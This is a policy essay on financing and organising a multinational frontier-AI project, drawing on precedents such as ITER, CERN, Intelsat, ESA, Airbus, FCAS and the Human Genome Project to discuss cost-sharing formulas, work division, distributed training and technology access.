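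National budgets can also arrive late or change without warning. The US Department of Energy planned to spend $160 million on ITER in the 2008 fiscal year. In December 2007, almost three months into that year, Congress cut the sum, leaving $37 million in 2023 dollars. American funding recovered to $180 million the next year, fell to $62 million in 2017 and reached $280 million in 2020. ITER holds a reserve that can cover some shortfalls. In 2024 it paid out €269 million more than it took in and still had €545 million at the end of the year, enough for about nine months at that year's rate of spending.

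Europe's larger share makes it more exposed to delays. In 2024 ITER put back the end of assembly by ten years, to 2035, and the end of the project by 17 years, to 2059. Science Business' *Changes in the scope and milestones for ITER* reports that EU auditors found the agency handling Europe's share had not tracked the resulting legal, technical and financial risks, which could jeopardise the EU's funding. The EU had budgeted €5.61 billion for 2021 to 2027, and a later budget will have to cover most of the added years.

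### Paying for use

Intelsat's members supplied capital as owners, according to their quotas, and paid as customers for each circuit they used. The owners received a return on their capital, as Hadshar and MacAskill describe in their history for Forethought. A country whose share of use matched its share of ownership would get back as an owner any profit it had paid as a customer, while a country that used less than its share earned money from the heavier users.

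Nobody has published a reliable forecast of how much five European governments would use a joint AI model. If, for illustration, the United Kingdom accounted for 35% of use, Germany 25%, France 20%, Italy 12% and Poland 8%, the United Kingdom would pay €3.5 billion and Poland €0.8 billion.

Charging by use encourages restraint, because members pay only for the capacity they consume. It also makes free riding difficult for anyone who needs the service every day. Its weakness is that it relies on forecasts, which members can skew. They have a reason to predict low use if the forecast sets only their bills, and high use if it also sets their votes. Intelsat's quotas set both, which may have led members to forecast more honestly.

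A forecast of use also leaves out a model's value as insurance. A government might normally run an American model and want the joint one only in case Washington cuts off its access. It would use the joint model very little, and so pay very little, but depend on it completely in a crisis. A minimum annual payment for every member would solve most of this problem.

### Barter and tiers of influence

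The partners in the International Space Station provide one another with hardware and transport instead of money where they can. Europe owes 8.3% of the common running costs of the non-Russian part of the station. It covered this share by flying cargo on five Automated Transfer Vehicle missions between 2008 and 2014, and has since built service modules for Orion, an American crew capsule. In return, it receives 8.3% of the crew time and other shared resources in that part of the station.

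Barter favours a country that can make something its partners need, and parliaments like it because the money is spent at home. It works badly when one side delivers first. Europe agreed to build two of the International Space Station's connecting modules in exchange for a shuttle launch of its Columbus laboratory, but the loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003 delayed that launch until 2008. A partner can also run out of useful things to offer. When its cargo flights to the station ended, Europe had to find something else that NASA would accept.

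For an AI project, the Netherlands might offer priority on ASML's chip-making machines, and Norway might offer cheap electricity, each for a share of the model's use. Such deals are hard to price because the value of what each side provides can change greatly within a year. A short contract would be safer than the long-term exchanges that suited the International Space Station.

Partner countries in the F-35 programme bought into one of three tiers by helping to fund the aircraft's development. The United Kingdom paid about $2 billion and became the only first-tier partner, with staff in the programme office and a say in the aircraft's requirements. Italy paid about $1 billion and the Netherlands about $800 million for the second tier. Canada, Australia, Norway, Denmark and Turkey paid roughly $100 million to $200 million each for the third, which gave them much less influence.

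Tiers let a small country join cheaply and raise more from a country that cares about the design. They also let every partner know its bill in advance, since the contributions were largely fixed sums. When development costs rose by many billions of dollars, the United States paid almost all of the increase. Third-tier partners could therefore buy the same aircraft after paying less than a tenth of what Britain had paid to develop it, and countries such as Japan and Israel bought it without joining. Only a lead partner that wants the product regardless of what the others contribute can afford such terms. None of the five countries in the example is in that position, so the table below has no column for tiers.

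### The example in full

Annual contributions to the €10 billion project, in billions of euros:

| Country | By income | Equal shares | French host pays five times each partner's share | By expected use | Half by income, half by use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 3.33 | 2.00 | 1.11 | 2.50 | 2.91 |
| United Kingdom | 2.45 | 2.00 | 1.11 | 3.50 | 2.98 |
| France | 2.11 | 2.00 | 5.56 | 2.00 | 2.06 |
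| Italy | 1.57 | 2.00 | 1.11 | 1.20 | 1.38 |
| Poland | 0.54 | 2.00 | 1.11 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Total | 10.00 | 10.00 | 10.00 | 10.00 | 10.00 |

Germany, the United Kingdom and Italy would all pay least if France hosted on ITER's terms. France would pay €3.45 billion a year more than under the income formula, for little obvious benefit. A reactor brings decades of construction work, but a data centre employs few people once it is running. The main attraction of hosting one is physical control of the model weights, which the other members will want the treaty to take away. CERN's practice of charging its two host states, France and Switzerland, no such premium is the better precedent for AI.

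The last column assumes that half of the budget goes on research and training and half on running the model. Only the running costs rise with use, so it makes sense to divide them by consumption and to divide the research and training costs by ability to pay. This also narrows the range of bills, since no country pays more than €3 billion. ITER is a partial precedent, because its members' shares change when construction ends. The American share will rise from 9% to 13% in the operating phase, and the European share will fall to 34%.

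### Costs that grow and hardware that ages

CERN's members can predict their bills. They raised their contributions by 0.39% for 2026, following an index of the laboratory's costs (CERN's *Two-Hundred-and-Twenty-Fifth Session of the Council* (2025)). If the AI project's budget grew 2.4-fold a year, the rate that Abecassis and colleagues use for training runs, a first-year budget of €10 billion would become €24 billion in the second year and €138 billion in the fourth. Poland's share under the income formula would rise from €0.54 billion to about €7.5 billion. Parliaments are unlikely to agree to pay a fixed percentage of a budget that grows this fast.

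The CERN Convention allows the Council to set a minimum period during which members must stay in a programme, and a limit on what the programme may spend in that time. The Council can later change either one only if no participating member votes against it. An AI project could work in two-year programmes on the same terms, so that each member would know the most it could owe. Founders would have to accept that if frontier AI becomes more expensive than they expected, the project will train a smaller model or fall behind, unless a lead partner covers the rest, as the United States did for the F-35.

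Computing hardware makes the problem worse because it loses value quickly. ITER's accounts spread the cost of experimental equipment over 20 to 30 years, but the cost of computers over four. On the four-year schedule, a €6 billion computing cluster loses €1.5 billion of value a year, and members have to pay that much each year to replace what is lost. A country that joined after two years should contribute towards the remaining €3 billion, not the original price. If the cluster lasted 25 years, €5.5 billion would remain at that point. CERN's practice of charging late joiners for past investment therefore raises much more money than it would in AI.

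An AI project might earn revenue, which CERN and ITER were not designed to do. If the project in the example sold €2 billion of services to outsiders, members could cut all their bills by a fifth or pay the money out in proportion to contributions, as Intelsat did with its returns. The two methods give the same result unless members divide the revenue differently from the costs. If they paid by income but divided the revenue equally, Poland would receive €0.4 billion on a contribution of €0.54 billion. Germany would object because it would receive the same amount on a larger contribution.

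Relying on sales revenue is more dangerous than dividing it badly. A project that needs sales to fund next year's training run will be under pressure to release models early, and it may have to compete with its own members' companies. Members should therefore set the budget as if there were no sales. ITER treats its bank interest similarly, spending it only when its council agrees.

### Pricing computing time

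Some members will want to contribute time on machines they already own, as EFAI's governments plan to do. If the project credited that time at a fixed rate, as ITER does with components, those members would gain at the project's expense, because the price of a given amount of computing tends to fall. At ITER, the members that made the components lost money because costs rose above the agreed values.

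Suppose a member promises 100 million GPU hours a year for five years, and the treaty credits it with $2 an hour, or $200 million a year. If the market price starts at $2 and falls by 30% a year, the hours will be worth $48 million in the fifth year. Over the five years, the member would receive $1 billion of credit for about $555 million of computing. Linking the credit to consumer prices, as ITER does, would widen the gap, since consumer prices usually rise.

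The project could avoid most of this by crediting members for useful operations instead of hours, and by resetting the price every six months based on what commercial data centres charge. It should also copy ITER's practice of giving credit only for work it has accepted. A thousand chips that are available only at weekends, in a centre with slow links to the others, may be of no use for a large training run. A member that contributes them should get little credit, even if it paid a great deal for them.

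The drawback of resetting the price is that a member that has promised a fixed value of computing would have to supply more hours each year, and some national computing centres would have to buy new machines to keep up. This is fair to members that pay cash, because their money buys newer chips every year, but governments should know about the obligation before they sign.

### When a member does not pay

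CERN's Convention lets the Council act against a member in arrears, though slowly. Under its two-year limit on debts, a member that stopped paying altogether would lose its vote only in the third year, once that year's contribution had also fallen due. A member that stops paying for only one programme loses its vote on that programme alone. The Council can, by a two-thirds majority of all members, restore the vote when the cause is beyond the member's control, or expel a member that fails to meet its obligations.

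CERN has treated Ukraine leniently since Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022. Ukraine is an associate member, which pays a reduced contribution and has no vote to lose. The Council waived the second instalment of Ukraine's 2022 contribution and has waived the whole amount every year since. Ukraine requested each waiver, so nobody had to apply a penalty. For 2026 it owed just over a million francs, which the full members covered in proportion to their own shares (CERN, 2026).

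Leniency cost the other members little in that case. Germany's share of Ukraine's bill was about 209,000 francs. If the United Kingdom failed to pay, the other members would have to increase their contributions by almost 18% to make up the difference. A project with five members is more exposed. Under the income formula, the other four would have to pay 50% more if Germany did not contribute.

The United States fell into arrears at UNESCO, a UN agency rather than a technology project. It stopped paying in 2011, after UNESCO admitted Palestine as a member, and lost its vote in 2013 under a two-year rule like CERN's. It still did not pay, left at the end of 2018, and began to settle the debt only after it rejoined in 2023.

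Losing a vote is a weak threat to a large member with a political reason not to pay, and two years is long enough in AI to train and replace several models. An AI project could bill its members quarterly and require each to keep six months of contributions on deposit, so that a late budget would not stop a training run. If the deposit ran out, the project could suspend the member's access to new models within weeks. It would need an exception, like CERN's, for a member that has been attacked or suffered a disaster, because that member may need the model more than ever.

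## Dividing the work without losing the schedule

Governments that pay for a joint project usually want contracts for their own firms, because the contracts bring jobs and skills. Armed forces also want some of the work done at home, because a country that has made part of a fighter jet can repair or alter that part without asking a foreign supplier.

Engineers would instead give each task to the best available team and keep closely connected parts together. When two teams build connecting parts, they have to agree on exact dimensions, signals and test dates, and a change by one team means more work for the other.

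In the Economics Observatory's *Global defence spending*, Keith Hartley, a defence economist at the University of York, writes that each partner in a joint fighter aircraft project demands a share of the advanced work on the airframe, engine and electronics, and the partners end up with duplicate flight test centres. Each also wants to make some of the aircraft, which leads to duplicate assembly lines. The Eurofighter Typhoon has four, one each in Britain, Germany, Italy and Spain.

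Britain's National Audit Office found the same pattern across a much larger group of projects. In 1998–99 the Ministry of Defence spent £1.3 billion on 64 joint equipment programmes with 19 partner countries. *Maximising the benefits of defence equipment co-operation* (2001) concluded that governments had often needed restrictive work-sharing rules to reach an agreement, but that the rules made the programmes more expensive to run and reduced the savings. The office suspected that the rules had also kept some promising projects from starting.

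### Europa, a rocket in national stages

The European Launcher Development Organisation (ELDO) divided its work almost entirely by country. Britain supplied the first stage of ELDO's Europa rocket, France the second and Germany the third. Italy made the test satellites, Belgium the ground guidance station and the Netherlands the telemetry equipment. Britain could reuse Blue Streak, a ballistic missile it had recently cancelled, as the first stage, and France could apply its work on the second stage to its own missiles. Inventing Europe's *Europa 2 as collection of national projects* explains that the members shared costs while each kept up its own expertise. As a result, none of them had much reason to build a common engineering team.

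Europa flew eleven times and never put a satellite into orbit.

| Date | Flights | What flew | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1964–1966 | 5 | British first stage, alone or with dummy upper stages | Four successes; safety officers destroyed one rocket after a false reading |
| 1967 | 2 | Working first and second stages | French second stage failed both times |
| 1968–1969 | 2 | All three stages | German third stage failed both times |
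| June 1970 | 1 | All three stages | Stages fired, but the nose cone did not come off and the rocket was too heavy to reach orbit |
| November 1971 | 1 | Europa 2, with an extra stage and new guidance | Guidance failed and the rocket broke up |

The British had been working on Blue Streak for years before ELDO existed, whereas the French and German stages were new, so Blue Streak's better record doesn't by itself show that the British were better engineers. American rockets of the late 1950s also failed often. But the Americans flew so many that they could find a fault and try again within weeks, while ELDO launched only six rockets with working upper stages in just over four years.

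ELDO's central staff also had little power to fix problems between the stages. Each government placed the contracts for its own part and supervised its own firms, and nobody had full authority over the whole rocket. According to *Europa 2*, an account by the French space agency CNES, an investigation traced the 1971 failure to a malfunction in the unit that measured the rocket's motion. A national programme could have had the same fault, but it would probably have had one chief engineer who could delay the launch until every supplier's equipment had passed tests together.

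In April 1973 France and Germany gave up Europa 2 in favour of a larger rocket, Europa 3B. Europa 3B never flew, but its first stage became the basis for Ariane's. ESA's *The origins of Ariane* recounts that a British minister had proposed in December 1972 that Europe combine ELDO with its sister organisation for space research. ESA replaced both in 1975.

Ariane's developers kept the national contracts but put the French space agency, CNES, in charge of the whole development on ESA's behalf. France paid more than 60% of the cost. German, Belgian and other firms still made parts, but to CNES's specifications. Ariane reached orbit on its first flight, in December 1979.

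### How ESA calculates a fair return

ESA's members still expect their money back in contracts, and the agency measures whether they get it. For each member it calculates a return coefficient:

return coefficient = the member's share of the value of contracts ÷ the member's share of contributions

If a country pays 10% of ESA's budget and its firms win 9% of the contracts, its return coefficient is 0.9. The ideal is 1. ESA gives more weight to technically demanding work, so that a country cannot receive its whole share in building maintenance while others design the satellites, and it calculates the coefficient cumulatively over several years. When a member's coefficient falls too low, ESA steers later contracts towards that country's firms. The ESA Convention originally set the minimum at 0.8, and members have since asked for a higher one.

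The rule has helped small countries build space industries they would not otherwise have, and it gives finance ministers a reason to contribute. Its drawbacks are mostly in the supply chain. A company bidding to build a satellite may have to choose, say, a Portuguese or Irish supplier over a better one elsewhere to make up the national shares.

ESA has recently tried choosing firms before governments commit money, rather than after, under the name "fair contribution". In its European Launcher Challenge, a competition for small-rocket companies, it preselected five firms in July 2025, and governments decided in November how much to pay to support the firms they favoured. This lets engineers choose before finance ministers do, but a government whose firms lose may pay nothing, and one whose firm wins may treat the programme as a national subsidy. The approach works best when several companies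 make separate products, because a project with a single product needs its money before anyone knows who will do all the work.

A milder reform is to stop demanding a fair return on every project. Britain, France, Germany and Italy created a joint procurement agency, OCCAR, on the principle of "global balancing", under which a country that gets little work from one programme can get more from another. Britain's National Audit Office supported the idea but wanted the Ministry of Defence to check that governments kept to it. A single AI project would have fewer contracts to balance than a procurement agency, so its members would have to wait several years for their shares to even out.

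### ITER, one machine from many factories

ITER's members divided the work of building a single machine among national agencies, which is harder than dividing the work on a series of satellites. When they signed the treaty in 2006, they expected to spend about €5 billion on construction and to begin experiments in 2016.

| Plan adopted | Start of experiments | Approximate cost of construction |
|---|---|---|
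| 2006 | 2016 | €5 billion |
| 2010 | 2019 | €15 billion |
| 2016 | 2025 | €20 billion |
| 2024 | 2034 | €25 billion |

Estimates of ITER's cost are rough because not all members publish what they spend on the parts they supply. In 2018 the US Department of Energy put the full cost at $65 billion, which ITER disputed.

The latest delay is shorter than the dates in the table suggest. Under the 2016 plan, ITER would have run a brief demonstration in an unfinished reactor in 2025, then stopped for several more years of assembly. The 2024 plan drops the demonstration and begins research with a more complete reactor. The date for running on deuterium and tritium, the fuel intended for fusion power stations, moved by only four years, from 2035 to 2039.

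Much of that delay came from manufacturing faults, on top of the pandemic. The edges of some Korean-made sections of the vacuum vessel did not match the design closely enough for the welding machines to join them. Cooling pipes on the heat shields around the vessel also cracked. In 2023 crews lifted out a module they had installed the year before and took it apart for repair.

By then South Korea had already taken over two of Europe's seven sections of the vessel, in 2016, to save time. Shifting work to whichever member is further ahead is sensible engineering, but the members did it only ten years after signing the treaty.

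National projects run late too, so not all of ITER's trouble comes from having seven members. France began building the Flamanville 3 nuclear reactor in 2007 and planned to finish in 2012, but did not connect it to the grid until December 2024. Its cost rose about fourfold, compared with roughly fivefold for ITER. Flamanville was a broadly familiar kind of power station with one owner, while nobody had built an experiment like ITER before. The comparison suggests that large nuclear projects are difficult under any form of management and that ITER's arrangements made its work harder, though nobody can measure by how much.

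Assembly has gone much better since the repairs. Crews placed the first repaired module in the reactor pit in April 2025 and have installed six more since. In July 2026 ITER expected to need about another year to install the last one (World Nuclear News, *In pictures*, 2026), but by November it had brought that date forward. Welders then have to join the nine 40-degree sections into a closed ring. All the large parts for the core have now reached the site. ITER's director-general, Pietro Barabaschi, credited the pace to close cooperation between the central organisation, the national agencies and industry (观察者网).

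It probably also helps that the hardest part of dividing the work is over. Once the finished parts are in one building, one organisation can decide what order to install them in. A joint AI project would never reach that stage, because its researchers would start designing the next model before finishing the current one.

### Airbus and the discipline of customers

Airbus shared its work among countries without giving each a veto over the design. France and Germany set it up in 1970 as a partnership between their aircraft makers, and Spanish and British firms joined later. For its first airliner, the A300, French firms made the cockpit and part of the central fuselage, and German firms made most of the rest of the fuselage. A Spanish firm made the horizontal tail. Airbus controlled the overall design, dealt with the airlines and tested the finished aircraft. Its technical director, Roger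 Béteille, could settle disputes between the partners' engineers.

Béteille did not always divide the work in proportion to each country's funding. Britain left the project in 1969, and a strict fair-return rule would have ended British work on it. Béteille wanted the wings from Hawker Siddeley, a British firm with extensive experience designing them. The company stayed on as a private contractor, and the German government helped pay for the wing.

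Airbus had to build an aircraft that airlines would buy, and no council could waive that requirement. The governments had first planned an aircraft with 300 seats and a new British engine. Béteille's team cut it to about 250 seats and chose an existing American engine, because airlines were more likely to buy that version. Sales were still poor for several years, and Airbus had many unsold aircraft before the American airline Eastern took four on trial in 1977 and ordered 23 more the following year. The governments lent much of the development money on terms that tied repayment to sales, so they had a reason to care whether the design suited customers.

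The arrangement had its own inefficiencies, because each partner both owned part of Airbus and supplied it, and could hide its true costs from the others while charging as much as possible for its parts. This was one reason the partners merged the operation into a single company in 2001. Even after the merger, engineers in Germany and France in the mid-2000s used different versions of the same design software for the A380, the largest airliner ever built. Wiring made in Hamburg did not fit when it reached Toulouse, and the resulting delays of up to two years cost billions of euros. A single company can fix such a mismatch by ordering everyone to use the same software, which ITER's managers could not do with seven agencies, but it still has to notice the mismatch in time.

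### The fighter that two firms both wanted to lead

FCAS had no accepted chief designer and no outside customers to settle arguments. France and Germany announced the project in 2018, and Spain joined in 2020. The French firm Dassault was to lead work on the fighter, while Airbus represented Germany and Spain. An equal split among the three countries therefore gave Airbus two thirds of the work, and Dassault complained that it was responsible for an aircraft it did not control.

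Dassault and Airbus never agreed on how to divide the work. Dassault reportedly wanted a larger share and Airbus an equal one, according to D'Urso (2026), in *France and Germany Set to End Future Combat Air System Program*. Their dispute stalled the project in the phase before they were to build a demonstrator. The demonstrator should have flown in 2026, and the fighter's planned entry into service slipped from 2040 to at least 2045. Years of argument over leadership and intellectual property finally outweighed the political goodwill between the two governments (Sprenger (2026), in *German, Spanish FCAS companies rally to preserve breakthrough fighter tech*).

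Within days of the decision to drop the fighter in June 2026, Airbus and seven other companies, most of them German, formed "Team Gen 6" and offered to build a replacement (Space War's *German consortium hopes to build new fighter jet after FCAS collapse*). They warned that Germany would lose expertise for good if funding stopped when the FCAS contracts ended at the end of the year. Germany's defence minister, Boris Pistorius, has ruled out a purely German fighter and plans to choose a direction by the end of March 2027.

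One option for Germany is to join the Global Combat Air Programme (GCAP), in which Britain, Italy and Japan are developing a fighter for 2035. Airbus's chief executive, Guillaume Faury, said in October that the company could take part (Euronews' *Airbus eyes UK-Japan-Italy fighter jet deal after rival collapse*, 2026). The Financial Times then reported that Italy's defence minister opposed an equal role for Germany and suggested observer status, which gives no role in the design. Italy denied opposing Germany and said observer status would only be a step towards full membership. But Rome and Tokyo reportedly fear that a fourth partner would slow the project and take work from their firms (Linnemann's *Kampfjet-Nachfolge*, 2026). The other option, a new European aircraft with Spain and perhaps Sweden, would not be ready until the early 2040s.

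Germany's difficulty shows a drawback of work shares that governments tend to overlook when they found a project. Once the founders have divided all the important tasks, a new member can get one only if an existing member gives it up. If the founders of a joint AI project hope to add members, they should leave some of the work unassigned.

### What each extra partner costs

Hartley's rule of thumb is that the total cost of development rises with the square root of the number of partners. If a national project would cost *C*, a joint project with *n* equal partners costs *C*√*n*, and each partner pays *C*/√*n*. If a fighter would cost one country €20 billion to develop, four countries would spend €40 billion on it together, or €10 billion each.

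The rule explains why governments keep starting joint projects that auditors criticise. Every member saves money even though the project as a whole wastes some. Under the rule, each additional partner also brings a smaller saving. Going from one partner to two cuts a country's bill by 29% of what the project would cost it alone, but going from four to five cuts it by only another 5% of that cost.

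The square root is one case of a general formula in which total cost rises with *n* to a power between 0 and 1. At 0, extra partners would add nothing to the total, and at 1, each partner would pay as much as it would alone. The table shows how much the choice of power matters.

| Partners | Total cost under Hartley's rule (national project = 1) | Each pays, power of 0.25 | Each pays, Hartley's rule (0.5) | Each pays, power of 0.75 |
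|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.41 | 59% | 71% | 84% |
| 3 | 1.73 | 44% | 58% | 76% |
| 4 | 2.00 | 35% | 50% | 71% |
| 7 | 2.65 | 23% | 38% | 61% |

The evidence cannot show which column is right. It comes mainly from a small number of European military aircraft and from the estimates of people who worked on them. When governments build an aircraft together, nobody finds out what a national version would have cost, so researchers have to compare the joint aircraft with different aircraft from different years.

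Joint development can cut each participant's funding by about a third, according to Flight International's account of a National Audit Office report. Under Hartley's rule, two partners would each save about that much, and four would each save half. The auditors also attributed only 2% of the cost overruns on British international programmes to cooperation. This doesn't refute the rule, because an overrun is the difference between the final cost and the budget, and a budget for four partners may already include the expense of four assembly lines.

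Hartley himself, writing with Braddon in *Collaborative projects and the number of partner nations* (2014), found no evidence that more partners lengthened development. This weakens the case for a related rule of thumb that development time grows with the cube root of the number of partners, which would mean a ten-year project took sixteen years if four countries shared it. A small regression and a comparison of Airbus with Boeing gave similar results, though Hartley and Braddon caution that poor data made the hypothesis hard to test. Their result fits the cases above, since Airbus had more partners than FCAS and much less trouble agreeing on a design. Who has the authority to decide seems to matter more than how many countries take part.

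For AI, the size of the penalty depends on what the project buys. If Hartley's rule applied to all the spending in the earlier example of five countries with €10 billion a year, they would get only what a single country could buy for €4.5 billion. With the cost of leading training runs growing 2.4-fold each year, they would be about eleven months behind an undivided project with the same budget. But chips cost the same whoever buys them. If €6 billion went on computing at market prices and the rule applied only to the other €4 billion, the project would get the equivalent of €7.8 billion and be three to four months behind. These figures are only illustrative, but they show why members should avoid turning the computing budget into another set of national work packages.

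### What an AI project can divide

A task is easy to give to another country if the teams involved rarely have to consult each other. Running a finished model is the easiest by that standard, because each member can serve its own users from its own data centre, and a fault in one centre need not affect users of the others.

Evaluation also divides well, and distance may improve it. A team in another country, with its own managers, has less reason to overlook a fault in a model that its colleagues have spent a year building. Members could run separate test centres for cyberattacks, biology, the law or their own languages. They could also share data preparation. The most expensive training data comes from experts who write and mark examples, and Finnish doctors or Italian engineers can do that in their own countries. The project would still need one team to decide which examples to use.

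That core team is the hardest part to divide. Its members choose the network design, data mixture and training settings, and each choice affects the others. For example, the settings may no longer work after a change in the data. If France were responsible for the data and Germany for the design, researchers would have to negotiate routine experiments between two agencies, much as ITER's engineers did with work on the vacuum vessel.

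There is also some evidence that the team needs a minimum size. Abecassis and colleagues point to Meta, which had plenty of computing power and data but seems to have struggled to reach the frontier, partly because it lacked enough leading researchers. This is weak evidence, because it comes from one company and Meta may have had other problems. But if a project has only a hundred people who know how to train a large model, it would be a poor use of them to send fourteen to each of seven countries. A team can work from more than one place, as Google's AI researchers do in London and California. But they share managers, tools and code, and Google doesn't have to ensure that London gets a set share of the interesting work.

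A fair-return rule would also fit AI badly because much of the money would leave the member countries. In the five-country example, the €6 billion for computing would go largely to American chip designers and their Asian suppliers, leaving only about €4 billion for members' own firms and staff. A country that pays a fifth of the budget, or €2 billion, could expect €0.8 billion in contracts. ESA's formula would not show this shortfall because it compares members only with one another, so the country's coefficient would still be 1. Governments should know the €0.8 billion figure before they promise jobs to voters.

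Airbus's market test would be easier to copy. Members could let their ministries and companies buy any model, and could then publish how many chose the joint one. If hardly any did, the managers would learn early that something was wrong. The test would need an exception for uses where a government accepts a weaker model to be independent of foreign suppliers. Otherwise the project might lose its funding for doing badly in the market, even though it exists partly as insurance.

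### Training one model across distant sites

If a model could learn equally well on computers in seven countries, members could each host a share of the main facility without slowing the researchers. The difficulty is that the chips must exchange a lot of data during training. Each group of chips works out how to adjust the model's weights, and the groups normally combine their adjustments after every step. For a model with 500 billion weights, at two bytes each, they must exchange about a terabyte, which takes 80 seconds over a connection of 100 gigabits a second. If each step takes ten seconds of calculation, the chips are idle for almost 90% of the time.

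DiLoCo, a method Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, reduces the number of exchanges. Each site trains its own copy of the model for several hundred steps, then the sites combine the results and start again from a common version. With 500 steps between exchanges, the chips in the example would calculate for 5,000 seconds and wait for 80, losing less than 2% of their time. However, the copies drift apart between exchanges, so the combined model may learn somewhat less from the same amount of computing. In experiments with eight groups of chips, DiLoCo matched ordinary training, but on models far smaller than those at the frontier.

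Others have since used the method on larger models. In late 2024 the company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights, on a trillion fragments of text, using computers across three continents. At the usual estimate of six operations per weight for each fragment, training took about 6×10²² operations. Kaplan's figure for most of Anthropic's 2026 models is up to 10²⁶, more than 1,600 times as many. INTELLECT-1 therefore showed that the method works over ordinary internet connections, but not that it would produce a frontier model.

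Large companies have instead built faster connections, which costs more. Google trained the largest version of its first Gemini model across several data centres in 2023, and in November 2025 Microsoft described a dedicated network joining sites in Wisconsin and Georgia. A connection a hundred times faster than the one in the example would cut the transfer from 80 seconds to less than one. Both companies own the computers at each end and can install the same chips and software everywhere. A joint project would need matching chips and software at several national computing centres, each with its own machines and users. If six sites finished their steps in 80 minutes and a seventh took two hours, the six would have to wait 40 minutes each time or carry on without it.

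Reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises on problems, is easier to spread across sites. Much of the computing goes into generating attempted solutions, which each site can do with its own copy of the model before sending back the results. Prime Intellect trained a 32-billion-weight model this way in 2025. As developers put more of their computing into this stage, distant sites become more useful.

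The European Union's seven planned gigafactories may test how far governments can divide the work without delaying it. The Commission wants them operating by mid-2028, according to Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train next-generation AI technologies* (2026). Each should be big enough for a large training run on its own. A joint project would do better to reserve one whole site for its main run than to divide the run among all seven for the sake of fairness. It could use the other six for practice problems, experiments and evaluation. Every site training with DiLoCo also needs a full copy of the weights, so dividing the run would mean protecting more copies.

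### When spreading the work is worth its price

Hartley accepts that collaboration brings some inefficiency, but that each partner may still pay less than it would alone. Critics of work shares often compare a joint project with an efficient one that nobody offered to fund. ITER is a reasonable example of partners staying in an inefficient project. None of its seven members has left since they signed the treaty, despite an 18-year delay to the start of experiments, and most have had factories at home whose work would stop if they left.

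Whether that support is worth the extra cost depends on how many countries would leave without it. Suppose four countries share a project under Hartley's rule, so that it costs twice as much as a national one and each pays half the national cost. Giving all the work to the best firms would cut the total to 1.2 times the national cost. If all four countries stay, each pays 30% of the national cost. If one leaves because its firms get no work, the other three pay 40% each, which is still less than before. But if two leave, the remaining two pay 60% each, which is more than before. The reform is therefore worth trying only if at least three of the four would stay.

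Work shares were much less effective in FCAS. The governments agreed on how to divide the work, but their firms had to carry it out, and each firm expected to be designing its own fighters long after the project ended. A work share that keeps a national competitor in business can also give it the means to leave the project. Hartley similarly notes in *The Economics of Smart Defense* that partners look for work that protects their own defence industries.

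An AI project could win members' support with less delay by giving them work that does not hold up the training of a model. Poland might run cybersecurity evaluations of models, and Italy might run a data centre that serves users across southern Europe. Both would bring skilled jobs, and if either fell behind, the core team could keep working. Some ministers will still want a laboratory in their own country to design part of the model. The project could let laboratories compete for that work by testing several teams' ideas on small models and adopting whichever works best. This could work as long as the research director makes the decision and the losing countries have agreed in advance to keep paying.

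## Deciding who may use and keep the technology

A country whose laboratory loses the competition to design part of the model has little reason to keep paying unless it can use the result. The Human Genome Project put its results online for anyone to use. Intelsat let its members use inventions they had jointly paid for, but only in Intelsat's own system. Urenco's member governments share a business but guard the design of its machines, and some plants now receive the machines sealed.

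### Daily release at the Human Genome Project

Geneticists in the 1990s usually released a DNA sequence when they published an article about it, long after they had produced it. In February 1996, leaders of the Human Genome Project met in Bermuda and agreed to release sequences much sooner. Large laboratories would post any assembled stretch of human DNA longer than 1,000 bases (the letters of the genetic code) on their websites, preferably every day, and send finished sequences to public databases immediately. *The Bermuda Triangle* (Maxson Jones, Ankeny and Cook-Deegan, 2018) traces these "Bermuda Principles" to biologists studying a small worm, who had long shared unfinished data to catch errors and avoid repeating one another's work.

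Daily release also made it hard to patent raw sequences, because an inventor generally cannot patent what is already public. American law allowed an inventor to apply for a patent up to a year after publication, but European law had no such grace period, so daily release put more patents at risk in Germany than in the United States.

Germany's research ministry had already promised industry that German laboratories could keep data confidential for up to six months, after which a group of eight drug and chemical companies would have three months to see it before the public. In March 1997 two senior American officials warned the ministry that a country with such restrictions was not really taking part in the project. By 1998 Germany had exempted its sequencing laboratories from the policy. Japan also gave way, without adopting a formal rule. The Americans had this influence because their National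 Institutes of Health and a British charity, the Wellcome Trust, paid for 90% of the human sequencing. Even so, in 1997 some laboratories were releasing data only every three months.

In May 1998 the geneticist Craig Venter and his partners announced a company, later named Celera, that would sequence the human genome sooner and far more cheaply than the public Human Genome Project. Celera planned to patent some genes, sell access to its database and release data every three months. Members of Congress asked whether taxpayers still needed a public project. The project's leaders replied that only they would guarantee everyone free access. To speed up, they concentrated the work in five large centres, switched to the same new machines as Celera and moved the finishing date from 2005 to 2003, with plans to produce a rough draft first. They also kept releasing their data, even though Celera used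 it.

The two sides announced their drafts together in June 2000. Celera never made its quarterly releases, and most users needed an expensive subscription to see much of its data. The economist Heidi Williams later compared genes that the public project had released first with genes that Celera had restricted. Maxson Jones and colleagues report that she found 20–30% more scientific citations for the openly released genes, and a similar gain in diagnostic tests. This difference arose even though Celera's restrictions lasted two years at most, until the public laboratories had sequenced the same genes.

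This is good evidence for publishing research that others can build on. It is weaker evidence for publishing model weights, because people who download them could use them to carry out cyberattacks, which they could not do with a DNA sequence. The openness also depended on two funders willing to threaten their partners, and a project with seven equal contributors might not have anyone in that position.

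### What Intelsat's members could learn

European governments joined Intelsat partly to gain access to American technology. Hadshar and MacAskill's history for Forethought lists "free access to all inventions, technical data and information" among the benefits of membership, but the text published by the UK Foreign Office is narrower. Contractors had to disclose inventions that came directly from work Intelsat paid for, and any member, or any firm in its country, could use them without royalties. That right covered only making equipment for Intelsat's satellites and the facilities that controlled them, so a French company could not use the inventions freely in a French satellite.

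Contractors kept the technology they had brought with them. Intelsat tried to secure members the right to use it on fair terms, but only where they needed it to apply the new inventions. For contracts signed before August 1964, including the one for the first satellite, Comsat promised only to use its best efforts to obtain the same rights to new inventions.

American arms-export rules limited access further. Hadshar and MacAskill note that Intelsat, as an international organisation, struggled to obtain technical information from military satellite systems. An AI project with an American partner could have the same difficulty, since a member's export law could override a promise to share weights. Founders should ask for a standing exemption before they sign. In 2024 the United States gave Australia and the United Kingdom such an exemption for much of their defence trade, though it kept a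 list of excluded technologies.

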